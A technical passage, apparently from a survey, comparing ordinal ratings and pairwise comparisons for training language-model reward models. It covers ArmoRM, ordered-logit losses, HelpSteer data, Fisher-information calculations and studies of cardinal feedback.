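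ArmoRM predicts 19 attributes from eight datasets, including HelpSteer's five. Some labels come from people and others from GPT-4. The original ratings were grades from 0 to 4, grades from 1 to 10 or true-or-false labels, and the researchers rescaled them all to run from 0 to 1. Most responses have labels for only a few attributes, so the loss skips the missing ones. The researchers took the network from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model, froze it, and trained only a linear layer to predict the 19 attributes.

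A second, smaller network, the gating layer, takes the representation of the prompt and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. With only two attributes, suppose response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while B scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the gating layer gives safety a weight of 0.2, A wins by 0.78 to 0.58. With a safety weight of 0.7, B wins by 0.78 to 0.48.

The gating layer learns to weight the attributes from pairwise comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss to train the preferred response in each pair to get the higher total. ArmoRM therefore uses ratings to define the attributes and comparisons to set their weights.

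Most of the 19 predictions rise with verbosity, and adding them up with weights that cannot be negative would carry this bias into the total. The researchers therefore subtract a multiple of predicted verbosity from each attribute's prediction, choosing the multiple so that the result has no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The correction is exact only for that dataset, and the correlation could return on the different responses a language model produces during reinforcement learning.

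ArmoRM scored 89.0 on a version of RewardBench that includes older test sets, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model whose network it reuses and 89.3 for the 340B HelpSteer2 model. The published comparison doesn't include ArmoRM with fixed weights, so the gain over the Bradley-Terry model could come from the gating layer, the additional data or the verbosity correction.

### The ordinal version

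An ordinal model can keep the shared network and replace the five predicted grades with five latent scores. Each attribute has its own score s_a and its own thresholds:

P(z_a ≤ k) = F(ζ_(a,k) − s_a), where s_a = w_a · h

The loss for one annotator's grades is the sum of the negative log-likelihoods:

−log P(z_1 | s_1) − log P(z_2 | s_2) − … − log P(z_5 | s_5)

If several annotators grade a response, the developer adds up their losses. The sum can skip missing grades, as in ArmoRM. An ordinal model also removes the need to rescale different datasets, because an attribute graded from 1 to 10 can have nine thresholds and a true-or-false label can have one.

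Separate thresholds are useful because annotators use the grades differently for each attribute. Suppose the shares of coherence grades 0 to 4 are 0.3%, 1%, 5%, 22% and 71.7%, which would give about the same mean and spread as in HelpSteer2. With all scores at 0, the thresholds would start at −5.81, −4.33, −2.70 and −0.93. A grade of 4 would then have a loss of 0.33 and a grade of 1 a loss of 4.61, so the rare low grades would strongly influence the coherence score.

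Researchers who evaluate language models sometimes use a more restricted model, in which all attributes share one latent quality. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies such a model, with adjacent-category logits, to ratings of summaries. Each attribute shifts the thresholds by its own constant, leaving their spacing unchanged. *AGORA* (2026) combines scores from several language-model judges with a more flexible cumulative-link model, in which each judge has its own thresholds and its own sensitivity to quality. Replacing the judges with attributes would give a compact model of HelpSteer's ratings.

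If all five attributes share one latent quality, they must rank responses in the same order or in exactly the reverse order. This is roughly true of helpfulness and correctness, but implausible for helpfulness and verbosity, which have a correlation of 0.06 in HelpSteer2. A reward model has enough data and parameters to learn a separate score for each attribute.

Adding up the log-likelihoods assumes that an annotator's five grades are independent given the scores. That assumption is doubtful if annotators have halo effects, where a favourable impression of a response would raise several grades at once. The individual scores can still be accurate, but a developer who treats the five grades as separate evidence will be overconfident. A joint model would have to include the dependence between grades.

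### What changes in code and cost

| | Regression | Ordered logit |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Individual or averaged grades | Individual whole-number grades |
| Outputs for each response | 5 predicted grades | 5 latent scores |
| Other output parameters | 5 constants | 20 thresholds |
| Loss | Sum of squared errors | Sum of negative log-likelihoods |
| Reward | Weighted sum of predicted grades | Weighted sum of mean grades or latent scores |

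The ordinal version has 15 more parameters, since 20 thresholds replace the five constants. If the final token's representation has 4,096 numbers, as in LLaMA 7B, a linear layer with five outputs needs 20,480 weights in either version. Nearly all the computation happens below the output layer, so training time and memory would hardly change.

Under squared error, training on the average of three grades is equivalent to training on each grade separately, apart from the weight each response gets. But an ordinal likelihood requires whole-number grades. If a developer averages and rounds, grades of 2, 3 and 3 and grades of 3, 3 and 4 both become a 3, although the second set indicates a better response. Keeping all three grades avoids this loss and preserves information about how much annotators disagree.

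HelpSteer2's short training run makes a separate learning rate for the thresholds especially important. Even at a rate of 0.001, Adam could move a threshold by only about 0.3 in 320 steps. A developer using this recipe should therefore initialize the thresholds from the grade frequencies and consider giving them a learning rate of about 0.01. The thresholds should also be kept in 32-bit precision, because common 16-bit formats can round small updates away.

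A simple implementation of the ordered-logit loss subtracts one cumulative probability from another and takes the logarithm. If the two are nearly equal, the difference may round to 0, which makes the loss infinite. For a middle grade, the developer can avoid this by computing the loss as the immediate-threshold loss plus −log(1 − e^(−w)), where w is the width of the grade's interval.

The developer also has to reconsider the attribute weights. HelpSteer2's weights apply to predicted grades, so the developer can reuse them if the model converts each latent score to a mean grade. They do not apply to the latent scores, because the unit of those scores depends on the noise. If annotators disagree a lot about an attribute, its latent scores cover a narrow range and have less influence on the total. That may be desirable for a poorly defined attribute, but not for one that is important and hard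 to judge.

Both regression and ordinal models can be used to reward a verbosity grade of 2 rather than ever more verbosity. With regression, the developer can subtract from the reward a penalty for the distance between the predicted grade and 2. With an ordinal model, the developer can include in the reward the probability that an annotator would give verbosity a 2.

### Is there a direct test?

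No published study appears to have tested ordered logit or probit against squared error on absolute ratings of language-model responses. The theory for a single attribute suggests that the ordinal models and squared error would rank responses similarly but differ more in their predicted grade probabilities. Nobody seems to have checked this with a reward model.

The closest studies each address a slightly different question. *Beyond Binary Preferences* uses ordered logit to train reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, but on graded comparisons instead of ratings, and its baselines are variants of the Bradley-Terry loss. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses ordered logit for absolute human ratings, but starts with the grade probabilities from a language-model judge. It converts these to a latent score, then fits an ordered logit that predicts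 the human grade from this score and features such as response length.

This method matched human judgements better than the judges' own outputs did across six judges and two benchmarks, one of absolute ratings and one of comparisons. However, it corrects an existing judge, and the improvement over uncorrected judges does not show whether a squared-error correction would have worked equally well.

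*Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026) tests CORAL, an ordinal output layer that uses one score with several thresholds, on large language models. The test questions have eight ordered answers from "none" to "all". With a 14-billion-parameter network, CORAL was right for 93% of the questions whose answer was "none" and 84% of those whose answer was "all", but only 11% of those whose answer was "some". The paper attributes this to the single set of weights that all the thresholds share. A reward model with the same weakness could still rank responses well, since confusing neighbouring middle grades need not put responses in the wrong order, but its predicted grade probabilities would be less trustworthy.

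### An earlier use in robotics

Robotics researchers had already learned rewards from ordinal ratings with a cumulative-link likelihood. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a toolbox for tuning robots to people's preferences, for example by adjusting the gait of an exoskeleton that moves a person's legs. The user tries a gait and can compare it with another, suggest an improvement, or give it an ordinal label.

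For an ordinal label o, POLAR uses the likelihood

P(o | r) = g((b_o − r) / c_o) − g((b_(o−1) − r) / c_o)

Here r is the reward of the gait, the b's are thresholds, g is a function such as the logistic, and c_o is the noise. Apart from the notation, this is the cumulative-link model with a spread of c_o. POLAR multiplies the likelihoods of all the feedback and combines them with a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar gaits have similar rewards. It therefore fits one reward function to both the ratings and the comparisons.

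The researchers recommend setting the noise higher for ordinal labels than for comparisons, because earlier studies found numerical scores less reliable. In simulations, each additional kind of feedback improved the results. The simulated users followed the formulas the toolbox assumes, so the simulations show that the method can combine the feedback correctly, but real users may not follow them.

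*ROIAL* (2020), a forerunner of POLAR, tested its method on three people without disabilities as they walked in an exoskeleton. The method usually predicted their ordinal labels to within one category. The researchers described the labels as very noisy, possibly because users' previous experience and the order of the gaits affected them. The labels were also meant to improve safety, because comparisons can show that one gait is better than another even when both feel unsafe. With labels, the algorithm can use a threshold on the reward scale to avoid gaits that the user would probably put in the lowest categories.

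Unlike a language-model reward model, POLAR tunes a handful of settings for one user and estimates only the rewards, with the thresholds supplied in advance. It therefore gives little guidance on learning thresholds together with a large network.

### HelpSteer3 and later models

NVIDIA stopped collecting numerical attribute ratings for HelpSteer3. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons graded from −3 to +3, covering general questions, science, code and 13 natural languages other than English. Three to five annotators compared each pair. The researchers filtered the verdicts much as they had filtered HelpSteer2's grades, then averaged and rounded those that remained. They used the comparisons to train Bradley-Terry and generative reward models.

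The written feedback in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) still includes a form of absolute rating. The researchers asked annotators to begin each comment by calling the response "not", "slightly", "partially", "mostly" or "perfectly" helpful. These five phrases form an ordered scale, and the dataset has up to three comments on each of more than 81,000 responses. The researchers used the comments to train a model that writes feedback, but a developer could extract the opening phrases and fit an ordinal reward model to them. That model would predict only helpfulness, because annotators no longer graded the other four attributes separately.

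*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model on which of two responses people preferred. The model gives a probability to each of several ordered ratings. An optional second method adds the coarser ratings "good", "normal" and "bad", and pushes each response's probability towards the matching part of the scale. The model outputs the rating probabilities directly instead of deriving them from a latent score and thresholds, so it is not a cumulative-link model.

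Adding the three labels changed the average benchmark score by −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on model size. The benchmarks mostly test whether a model ranks responses correctly, so they would miss much of the benefit of knowing whether a response is good in absolute terms.

Absolute ratings are still used in 2026, though often to evaluate models rather than to train new ones. *Poolwise* uses the original HelpSteer grades to test 18 existing reward models, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying how reward models work internally, uses ArmoRM as a test case. Katoch and colleagues point out that a comparison cannot record that both responses are bad, which is one reason some benchmarks still collect separate scores.

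## What can ratings reveal that comparisons cannot, and the reverse?

A reward model trained only on comparisons can learn which response to a prompt is better, but its training loss does not determine whether either response is good. Ratings can provide this information if annotators apply the same standard to every prompt. Comparisons can show which of two responses is better even when both would receive the same rating.

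### The missing level

Take any function c that depends only on the prompt, and add it to the reward, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y) − r′(x, y′) = [r(x, y) + c(x)] − [r(x, y′) + c(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the rewards only through the difference between two responses to the same prompt. If r and r′ differ only by a constant for each prompt, they have the same loss on any set of comparisons, however large, even if the constant varies between prompts. The same holds for graded comparisons if the loss uses only the difference in rewards.

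In the next table, c is −5 for the first prompt and 5 for the second.

| Prompt | Response | Grade | r | r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| 1 | B | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| 2 | C | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | D | 0 | −2 | 3 |

Both reward functions score A above B and C above D by 1, with a loss of 0.31 per comparison. But r′ scores the poor response C far above the excellent response A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model's zero is arbitrary for each prompt, and advises against treating its raw score as absolute.

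The missing level matters when a developer keeps the best 30% of responses across many prompts as training data, or sends every answer below a certain reward to a human. It does no harm when a developer picks the best of several responses to one prompt, or in reinforcement learning, because the language model does not choose its prompts and c(x) adds the same amount to the reward whatever the model answers.

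Annotators could compare responses to different prompts instead. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows this and argues that such comparisons can be more accurate, because rewards tend to differ more between prompts than within one. If there were enough of these comparisons to connect all the prompts, only one overall constant would remain unknown. But annotators would have to decide whether a recipe is better as a recipe than a proof is as a proof, and they still could not record that both are bad.

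### How ratings supply the level

For several responses to one prompt, let e be the error r − z of each response. The mean squared error then splits into two parts:

mean of e² = mean of (e − ē)² + (r̄ − z̄)²

The bars denote averages over the prompt's responses. The first part depends only on differences between those responses. The second part pulls the prompt's average reward towards its average grade, and a Bradley-Terry loss has no equivalent.

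*Poolwise* tests what the second part of the loss contributes. The researchers trained small reward models on HelpSteer with the full loss, with the average grades shuffled between prompts, or without the second part. Each model selected the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the model trained with the full loss selected responses rated 0.118 higher for helpfulness than the model trained without the second part did, and 0.111 higher than the one trained on shuffled averages. But the model trained without the second part was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%). A benchmark that only compares responses to the same prompt would therefore have given a higher score to the model that was worse at selection.

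Models trained on comparisons can still end up with a useful score level for each prompt. For six released reward models, the researchers subtracted from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. This removes the level without changing any ranking within a prompt. The average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.15 to 0.33 for the three models trained on comparisons and by 0.07 to 0.15 for the three trained on ratings.

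This is probably because a network uses the same weights for every prompt. If it learns from one prompt's comparisons to give factual errors a lower reward, it will probably do the same on other prompts, though the loss does not guarantee this.

### Do annotators use the same thresholds for every prompt?

An ordinal model also determines the level of the scores for each prompt, as long as the thresholds are the same for every prompt. The probability of a grade at or below k is F(ζ_k − s), where s is the response's score and ζ_k is the threshold, so adding c(x) to the scores for one prompt changes the predicted grades and worsens the fit. The predictions stay the same only if the same constant is added to all scores and thresholds.

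Suppose instead that annotators are more lenient with hard questions, and give a 4 to an answer that is "good, considering". Their thresholds for prompt x are then ζ_k + c(x), and

F([ζ_k + c(x)] − [s + c(x)]) = F(ζ_k − s)

The level has cancelled out, just as it does in the Bradley-Terry loss.

Ratings alone cannot reveal this kind of leniency, because a high average grade could mean good responses or low thresholds. They can only show whether the gaps between thresholds change from prompt to prompt. To test for a shift, a developer needs an outside measure of quality. For example, annotators could grade program-checked answers to easy and hard mathematics problems. If equally complete, correct answers get more 4s on the hard problems, the thresholds shift with difficulty.

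The HelpSteer datasets offer indirect evidence. If annotators adjusted fully to each prompt, average grades would hardly differ between prompts. This is roughly the pattern in HelpSteer2 but not in HelpSteer, although the choice of responses may also have contributed to the difference. Noisy grades do not explain it, because after correcting for noise, *Poolwise* estimates that 32% to 42% of the variance in helpfulness lies between prompts in HelpSteer, compared with only about 2% in HelpSteer2.

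In *Poolwise*, training on HelpSteer2's average grades improved selection by 0.060 points compared with omitting them. The model trained with these grades also beat a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same pairs by 0.180.

*Poolwise* also used prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as a required word count. When the level was removed from the six released models' scores, the share of selected responses that followed the instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. The level therefore evidently reflects more than annotators' leniency. However, this finding is about reward models, and the thresholds of the people who graded their training data remain untested.

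### Differences inside one grade

Comparisons do better than ratings when the scores of two responses fall in the same interval. With thresholds of −2.5, −1, 0.5 and 2, scores of 0.6 and 1.9 both fall in the interval for grade 3, and scores of 4 and 5.3 in the interval for grade 4. Each pair differs by 1.3. The table compares the results when an annotator rates each response once with the results when the annotator forms the same two noisy impressions but reports only which is higher.

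| Outcome | Scores 0.6 and 1.9 | Scores 4 and 5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The better response gets the higher grade | 56% | 12% |
| Both get the same grade | 25% | 85% |
| The worse response gets the higher grade | 19% | 3% |
| A comparison favours the better response | 71% | 71% |

Comparisons work equally well anywhere on the scale, but their advantage over ratings is small in the middle and larger at the top. With ties broken at random, ratings identify the better response 69% of the time in the middle, but only 54% of the time at the top, where nearly every response gets a 4. This matters more as language models improve and more of their answers deserve the top grade. HelpSteer2's annotators often had consistent preferences between responses they had graded equally.

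### How much information does each judgement carry?

Fisher information measures how precisely a judgement determines a score. If each of n independent judgements carries information I, the variance of the best estimate is about 1/(nI). For ordered logit with known thresholds, I is the average squared slope of the loss.

Suppose first that the annotator could report an impression on an infinitely fine scale. The slope, P(z > k) − P(z < k), then becomes 1 − 2u, where u is the probability of an impression lower than the one observed. Since u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average of (1 − 2u)² is 1/3.

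Rounding the impression to a grade loses some of this. If p_k is the probability of grade k, the information is

I = (1 − p_0³ − p_1³ − p_2³ − p_3³ − p_4³) / 3

At s = 1, the cubed grade probabilities add up to 0.08, so the information I is 0.31. A five-grade rating therefore keeps 92% of the information in a rating on an infinitely fine scale. At s = 5, where 95% of the grades are 4s, I falls to 0.045.

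If two responses with s = 1 are each rated once, the estimated difference between their scores has a variance of 1/0.306 + 1/0.306, or about 6.5.

Now suppose the annotator forms the same two impressions but reports only which is higher. If the responses are equally good, the annotator chooses each with probability 1/2. Making one better by a small amount d raises its probability to 1/2 + d/6. The variance of a fifty-fifty choice is 1/4, so the information about the difference is (1/6)² / (1/4) = 1/9, and the variance of the estimate is 9, which is higher than with the two ratings.

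The standard Bradley-Terry model assumes less noise. A small difference d adds d/4 to the probability of preferring the better response, so the information is (1/4)² / (1/4) = 1/4 and the variance is 4. With this lower noise, the comparison is more informative than the ratings, so the better choice depends on how noisy each judgement is. For two responses at s = 1, the comparison is more informative once its noise is about 15% lower than the combined noise of two separate impressions.

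Comparisons could well be less noisy than ratings, because when someone reads two responses together, a bad mood or an odd interpretation of the prompt affects both and partly cancels out. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives the related reason that comparisons avoid an evaluator's tendency to give inflated or conservative scores.

The scores of the two responses matter as well. The table gives the variance of the estimated difference from one judgement of each kind.

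| Scores | Two ratings | Comparison of two separate impressions | Comparison with standard Bradley-Terry noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 6.5 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 and 3 | 10.0 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 and 5 | 44 | 9 | 4 |
| −1 and 3 | 8.2 | 32 | 57 |

For two equally good responses above about 2.8, the comparison does better than ratings even with the higher noise. Ratings are much better at measuring a large difference. If annotators nearly always choose the same response, their choices hardly show how much better it is, which is why the less noisy comparison does worse in the last row.

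### Are comparisons less noisy in practice?

Anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison, but not the reverse. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that ratings are still not necessarily as informative as comparisons. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information. They argue that the inequality does not apply here because people who compare two things do not first score each one and then subtract.

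The researchers tested this in seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers in each. Some workers gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities, while others judged which of two quantities was larger. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors.

| Task | Errors, direct comparisons | Errors, converted numbers | Median time, comparisons | Median time, numbers |
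|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

Comparisons were also faster and more consistent in the two tasks without a correct answer, judging advertising taglines and search results. The difference in consistency was small for taglines, with 29% disagreement for comparisons and 31% for ratings, and these are the closest of the seven tasks to judging helpfulness.

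A method with fewer errors per judgement can still give worse final estimates, because a numerical rating can carry more information than a comparison. Shah and colleagues therefore estimated the underlying quantities from the combined answers of five workers at a time. Comparisons gave about half the squared error of ratings for distances (0.168 against 0.330), but the errors were almost equal for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons also ranked the items better in all three tasks checked.

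Their theorem shows that, given enough judgements, which method is better depends on the noise levels and not on the number of judgements. But its upper and lower bounds on the error from comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000, so it can't show which method is better when their errors are similar. They recommend a small pilot on items with known answers. For a reward model, a developer could have annotators rate and compare the same responses, then estimate both noise levels on one latent scale.

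The workers had to come up with their own numbers, which is harder than choosing among five grades with written descriptions. Rating instead of comparing may therefore reduce accuracy less for annotators who use such grades to rate helpfulness than it did for these workers.

### Comparisons as coarsened ratings

Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2026), in *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences*, take the opposite view of comparisons, as ratings with some of the detail removed. The simplest case has two grades, thumbs-down and thumbs-up. If the probability of a thumbs-up is σ(s − ζ_0) for one response and σ(s′ − ζ_0) for the other, then

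P(only the first gets a thumbs-up) / P(only the second does) = e^(s − s′)

Among pairs with different ratings, the first response therefore wins with probability σ(s − s′), as in the Bradley-Terry model. This probability excludes ties and doesn't depend on the threshold, which cancels. If two responses each have a 95% chance of a thumbs-up, their ratings tie about 90% of the time, and each response wins half of the remaining cases. The same is true if each has a 5% chance, so the comparisons look identical even though the first pair is excellent and the second is terrible.

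For longer scales, Chen and colleagues model grades as finishing times in a race. Each item's time is random, and its grade is that time rounded down to a whole number, with lower grades better. As the rounding becomes finer, ties disappear and the finishing order follows the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two items. This link requires a particular distribution of grades. Comparing two ordered-logit grades on a five-point scale does not give exact Bradley-Terry probabilities.

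They also prove that, under their rating model, converting ratings on a scale of three or more grades into a ranking loses information about every combination of the model's parameters, even if the ranking keeps ties. In the race with two equally good items, the ranking keeps as little as half the information about the difference between them. In the logistic calculation above, where the ratings are perfectly fine-grained, a comparison keeps two thirds of the information about the difference, because the variance of the estimate rises from 6 to 9.

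This is a strong argument against converting existing ratings into comparisons, but a weaker one against asking annotators to compare responses directly, since a direct comparison is a new judgement with its own noise.

Chen and colleagues' own model keeps the full ratings and links them by making the log-odds between neighbouring grades for each item depend on the same person's grades for the other items. Applied to HelpSteer, it could let a high verbosity grade change the odds of a high helpfulness grade, a dependence that separate ordinal likelihoods for each attribute leave out. Normalising the probabilities requires a sum over every combination of grades. Five attributes with five grades each give only 3,125 combinations, but the number grows quickly as attributes are added, so the researchers estimate the sum by sampling.

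The measured gains are small. The researchers simulated five-grade ratings from their own model, which then had a Brier score of 0.1449 for predicted preferences (a squared error, so lower is better). A Bradley-Terry model that allows ties scored 0.1451, and the true probabilities scored 0.1441.

The researchers then used 234 people's ratings of five films from MovieLens, and held out 64 people for testing. With ties broken at random, the total error in predicted preferences was 0.65 for the joint model and 0.72 for Plackett-Luce. The joint model did best on films that people liked about equally, where ignoring the size of a difference does the most harm. But this is one small test set, and the Plackett-Luce model had to treat every tie as a win for one film. When the researchers reduced the ratings to two grades and used a comparison model that allows ties, the two approaches gave very similar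 predictions. They cite HelpSteer as a motivation but leave training a reward model for future work.

### Using both

A developer can also collect both kinds of judgement and fit them to the same scores. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, do this by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score θ_0 they estimate from the data. If b and c are two items with scores θ_b and θ_c, the probability of a comparison result v is proportional to

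f(v) · exp(v · (θ_b − θ_c))

and the probability of a rating t for item b is proportional to

g(t) · exp(t · (θ_b − θ_0))

The developer chooses the functions f and g, which determine the possible answers and how likely each is when the two scores are equal.

Their main structural theorem shows that adding the imaginary item turns the whole model into a generalised Bradley-Terry model. Several useful properties follow. If the scores are linear and the parameters have a normal prior, the loss is strongly convex, so there is a single best estimate. Raising one of an item's ratings cannot lower its score relative to θ_0. And if the possible ratings are bounded, changing one judgement can move the scores only by a limited amount.

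For whole-number ratings, this is an adjacent-category model in which g fixes the spacing of the thresholds and training estimates only their common position. It therefore learns the missing level but not whether the steps between grades are equal. A reward model could learn both the level and the spacing by adding an ordered-logit loss for the ratings to a Bradley-Terry loss for the comparisons. The model would need an extra parameter for the noise in the comparisons, because ratings and comparisons may not be equally noisy.

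In simulations with 100 items and equal costs, Fageot and colleagues found that ratings, comparisons and an even mixture recovered the scores about equally well, with a slight edge for comparisons. Mixing helped in a setting with these features:

- Errors on the best items count far more than errors on the others.
- A few items are much better than the rest.
- A comparison costs three or eight times as much as a rating.
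- The ratings come first, and the comparisons then concentrate on the items that did well.

With the largest budget and items grouped into five clusters, mixing ratings and comparisons gave a weighted correlation with the true scores of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for either alone. The result hardly changed as the share of the budget used for comparisons went from 10% to 90%. Ratings identify the good items using little of the budget, and comparisons then rank those items.

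Some of this gain may come from choosing better pairs. A developer who buys only comparisons has no ratings to guide that choice, but could use early comparisons instead. The largest budget would pay for 1,000 ratings of every item, far more than anyone collects for a language model's response. The pattern still fits the information table, where ratings work well in the middle of the scale and comparisons work better at the top.

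### The case for cardinal feedback

Whitfill and Slocum argue that comparisons lack something more important than the level. They call feedback cardinal if it measures how much better one response is, and they prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always find the language model a developer would most prefer. The argument has four premises:

1. The developer has consistent preferences between whole language models. They satisfy the standard axioms of expected-utility theory, which makes them equivalent to maximising a sum of rewards over prompts.
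2. The data record only which of two responses to the same prompt is better.
3. The developer could have any preferences that satisfy the axioms.
4. The algorithm may have to choose between language models that are better on different prompts.

Suppose two models differ only in that model 1 answers a question about drug doses better and model 2 writes a better limerick. One developer cares mostly about the drug question and prefers model 1, while another cares mostly about limericks and prefers model 2. Both agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they supply identical comparisons. The algorithm must therefore choose the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the model they like less.

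The proof is sound, but it concerns the worst case and assumes that comparisons stay within one prompt. The question "Would you rather fix the drug answer or the limerick?" compares across prompts but is still ordinal, and the answers to it would distinguish the two developers.

The developer needs a common unit, so that an improvement of 1 on one prompt is worth as much as an improvement of 1 on another. The missing level doesn't cause the problem, because Whitfill and Slocum show that two reward functions lead to the same preferences between language models exactly when one equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus any function of the prompt.

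The Bradley-Terry model does supply a unit, based on how often annotators choose each response, but annotators can agree often even when the difference is unimportant. Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets compare each pair only once, so nobody observes these frequencies directly. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs.

They also report that the amounts annotators would pay for an improvement do not follow a logistic distribution, and take this as evidence against Bradley-Terry. That argument is less convincing, because the model's logistic assumption is about the noise in each choice, not about how the sizes of improvements vary across pairs.

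In one experiment, they measured the problem in a simple case, where annotators judged two language models that differed on only three prompts and so could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts annotators would pay favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and training on binary choices did so in 83.3%. Comparisons were usually enough, but in the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on amounts was right 92% of the time and training on binary choices 33%.

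In a larger experiment, they trained language models directly on either payments or binary choices. On new pairs, both models favoured the preferred response about equally often (51.6% with payments and 51.1% with binary choices). When they weighted each pair by what the annotator would pay, the figures were 56.7% with payments and 52.8% with binary choices. The model trained on binary choices did better on differences of style.

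### Do Likert grades supply what the argument requires?

Whitfill and Slocum say that Likert ratings do not provide cardinal information, because a 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times less good than a 5 out of 5. That test is stricter than their theorem requires. The zero point can differ for every prompt, so ratios between grades don't matter, but ratios between differences in grades do. Going from 1 to 3 would have to be worth twice as much as going from 3 to 4, and the same step would have to be worth the same on every prompt.

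The steps between grades are not necessarily equal, but a developer can assign a value to each grade. Comparing grades across prompts is harder. Suppose that annotators grade two answers to the drug question 2 and 4, and also grade two limericks 2 and 4. The two developers in the example above could agree with all four grades and still prefer different language models. The impossibility proof therefore also applies to grades if they measure only how well a response serves its own prompt.

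A developer can get round this by asking annotators to take the consequences into account, so that a dangerous answer gets a 0 and a dull limerick gets a 2, or by keeping the ordinary grades and weighting each type of prompt separately. Both options add a judgement about importance that neither the ordinary grades nor an ordinal likelihood can provide.

Willingness to pay includes that judgement, but it assumes that a dollar is worth the same at every amount and that the annotators' priorities match the developer's. Whitfill and Slocum employed five annotators, who agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples. Giving an amount took only 6–10% longer than making a binary choice. Whitfill and Slocum did not collect Likert grades for the same pairs, so it is unknown how much of the benefit ordinary ratings would have provided.

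## Which trains the better reward model on matched data, ratings or comparisons?

Large reward models trained on ratings have been about as accurate as those trained on comparisons of the same responses to the same prompts. Training on ratings and then on comparisons worked slightly better than training on either alone. Smaller models have done much better with regression on ratings than with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, although unstable training may explain much of that gap. None of these tests included an ordinal likelihood.

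### Ratings and comparisons that disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, made an early attempt to compare the two. Their annotators rated each response from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, on a scale of 1 to 7, and separately chose the better of two responses or declared a tie. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons, counting equal ratings as a tie. The table shows the results for 500 pairs that people judged.

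| Result from ratings | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods gave different results for 59% of pairs, and in most of these one method produced a tie and the other a winner. They produced opposite winners for 14% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

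Much of this disagreement would probably occur between any two annotators. Bansal and colleagues also checked how well one person's comparisons matched the majority verdict of three others, and got a score of 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side declared a tie. Scoring the table in the same way gives 63.1%, so converted ratings matched direct comparisons about as well as people's comparisons matched each other. Neither score is far above the 55% or so that random verdicts would get.

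The cause of the remaining contradictions is unclear. According to the abstract, people gave denser responses higher ratings but preferred accuracy when comparing. In the paper's worked example, however, annotators preferred the denser response when comparing and gave it a lower rating.

The researchers also trained two reward models on judgements from GPT-3.5 Turbo, one with squared error on ratings and one with the Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions. People then judged these picks against answers from an older OpenAI model.

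When people judged by comparing responses, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the rating-trained model's 39.2%, and random picks 33.9%. When people rated the responses instead, the two models did about equally well: the comparison-trained model gained 4.3 points over random picks and the rating-trained model 5.0. Which model did better therefore depended on how people judged the final responses. This matters for the later tests because their benchmark, RewardBench, consists entirely of comparisons.

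### The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset

Wang and colleagues built *HelpSteer2-Preference* to test both kinds of reward model on good human labels for the same responses. Annotators rated each of the two responses to a prompt, then compared them on a scale from −3 to +3.

The guidelines put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They told annotators to choose "much better" if only one response was correct, and "slightly better" for minor differences in clarity or formatting. If responses were otherwise tied, annotators were to prefer the shorter one. This rule, rather than finer judgements of quality, may explain some of the consistent preferences that the researchers found in 45.5% of equally graded pairs.

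Three to five annotators compared most pairs. The researchers kept the three verdicts closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three verdicts differed by more than 2. For example, a pair with verdicts of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because the closest three, −1, 2 and 3, differ by up to 4. They also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to 0, such as a pair with verdicts of −1, −1 and 1. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

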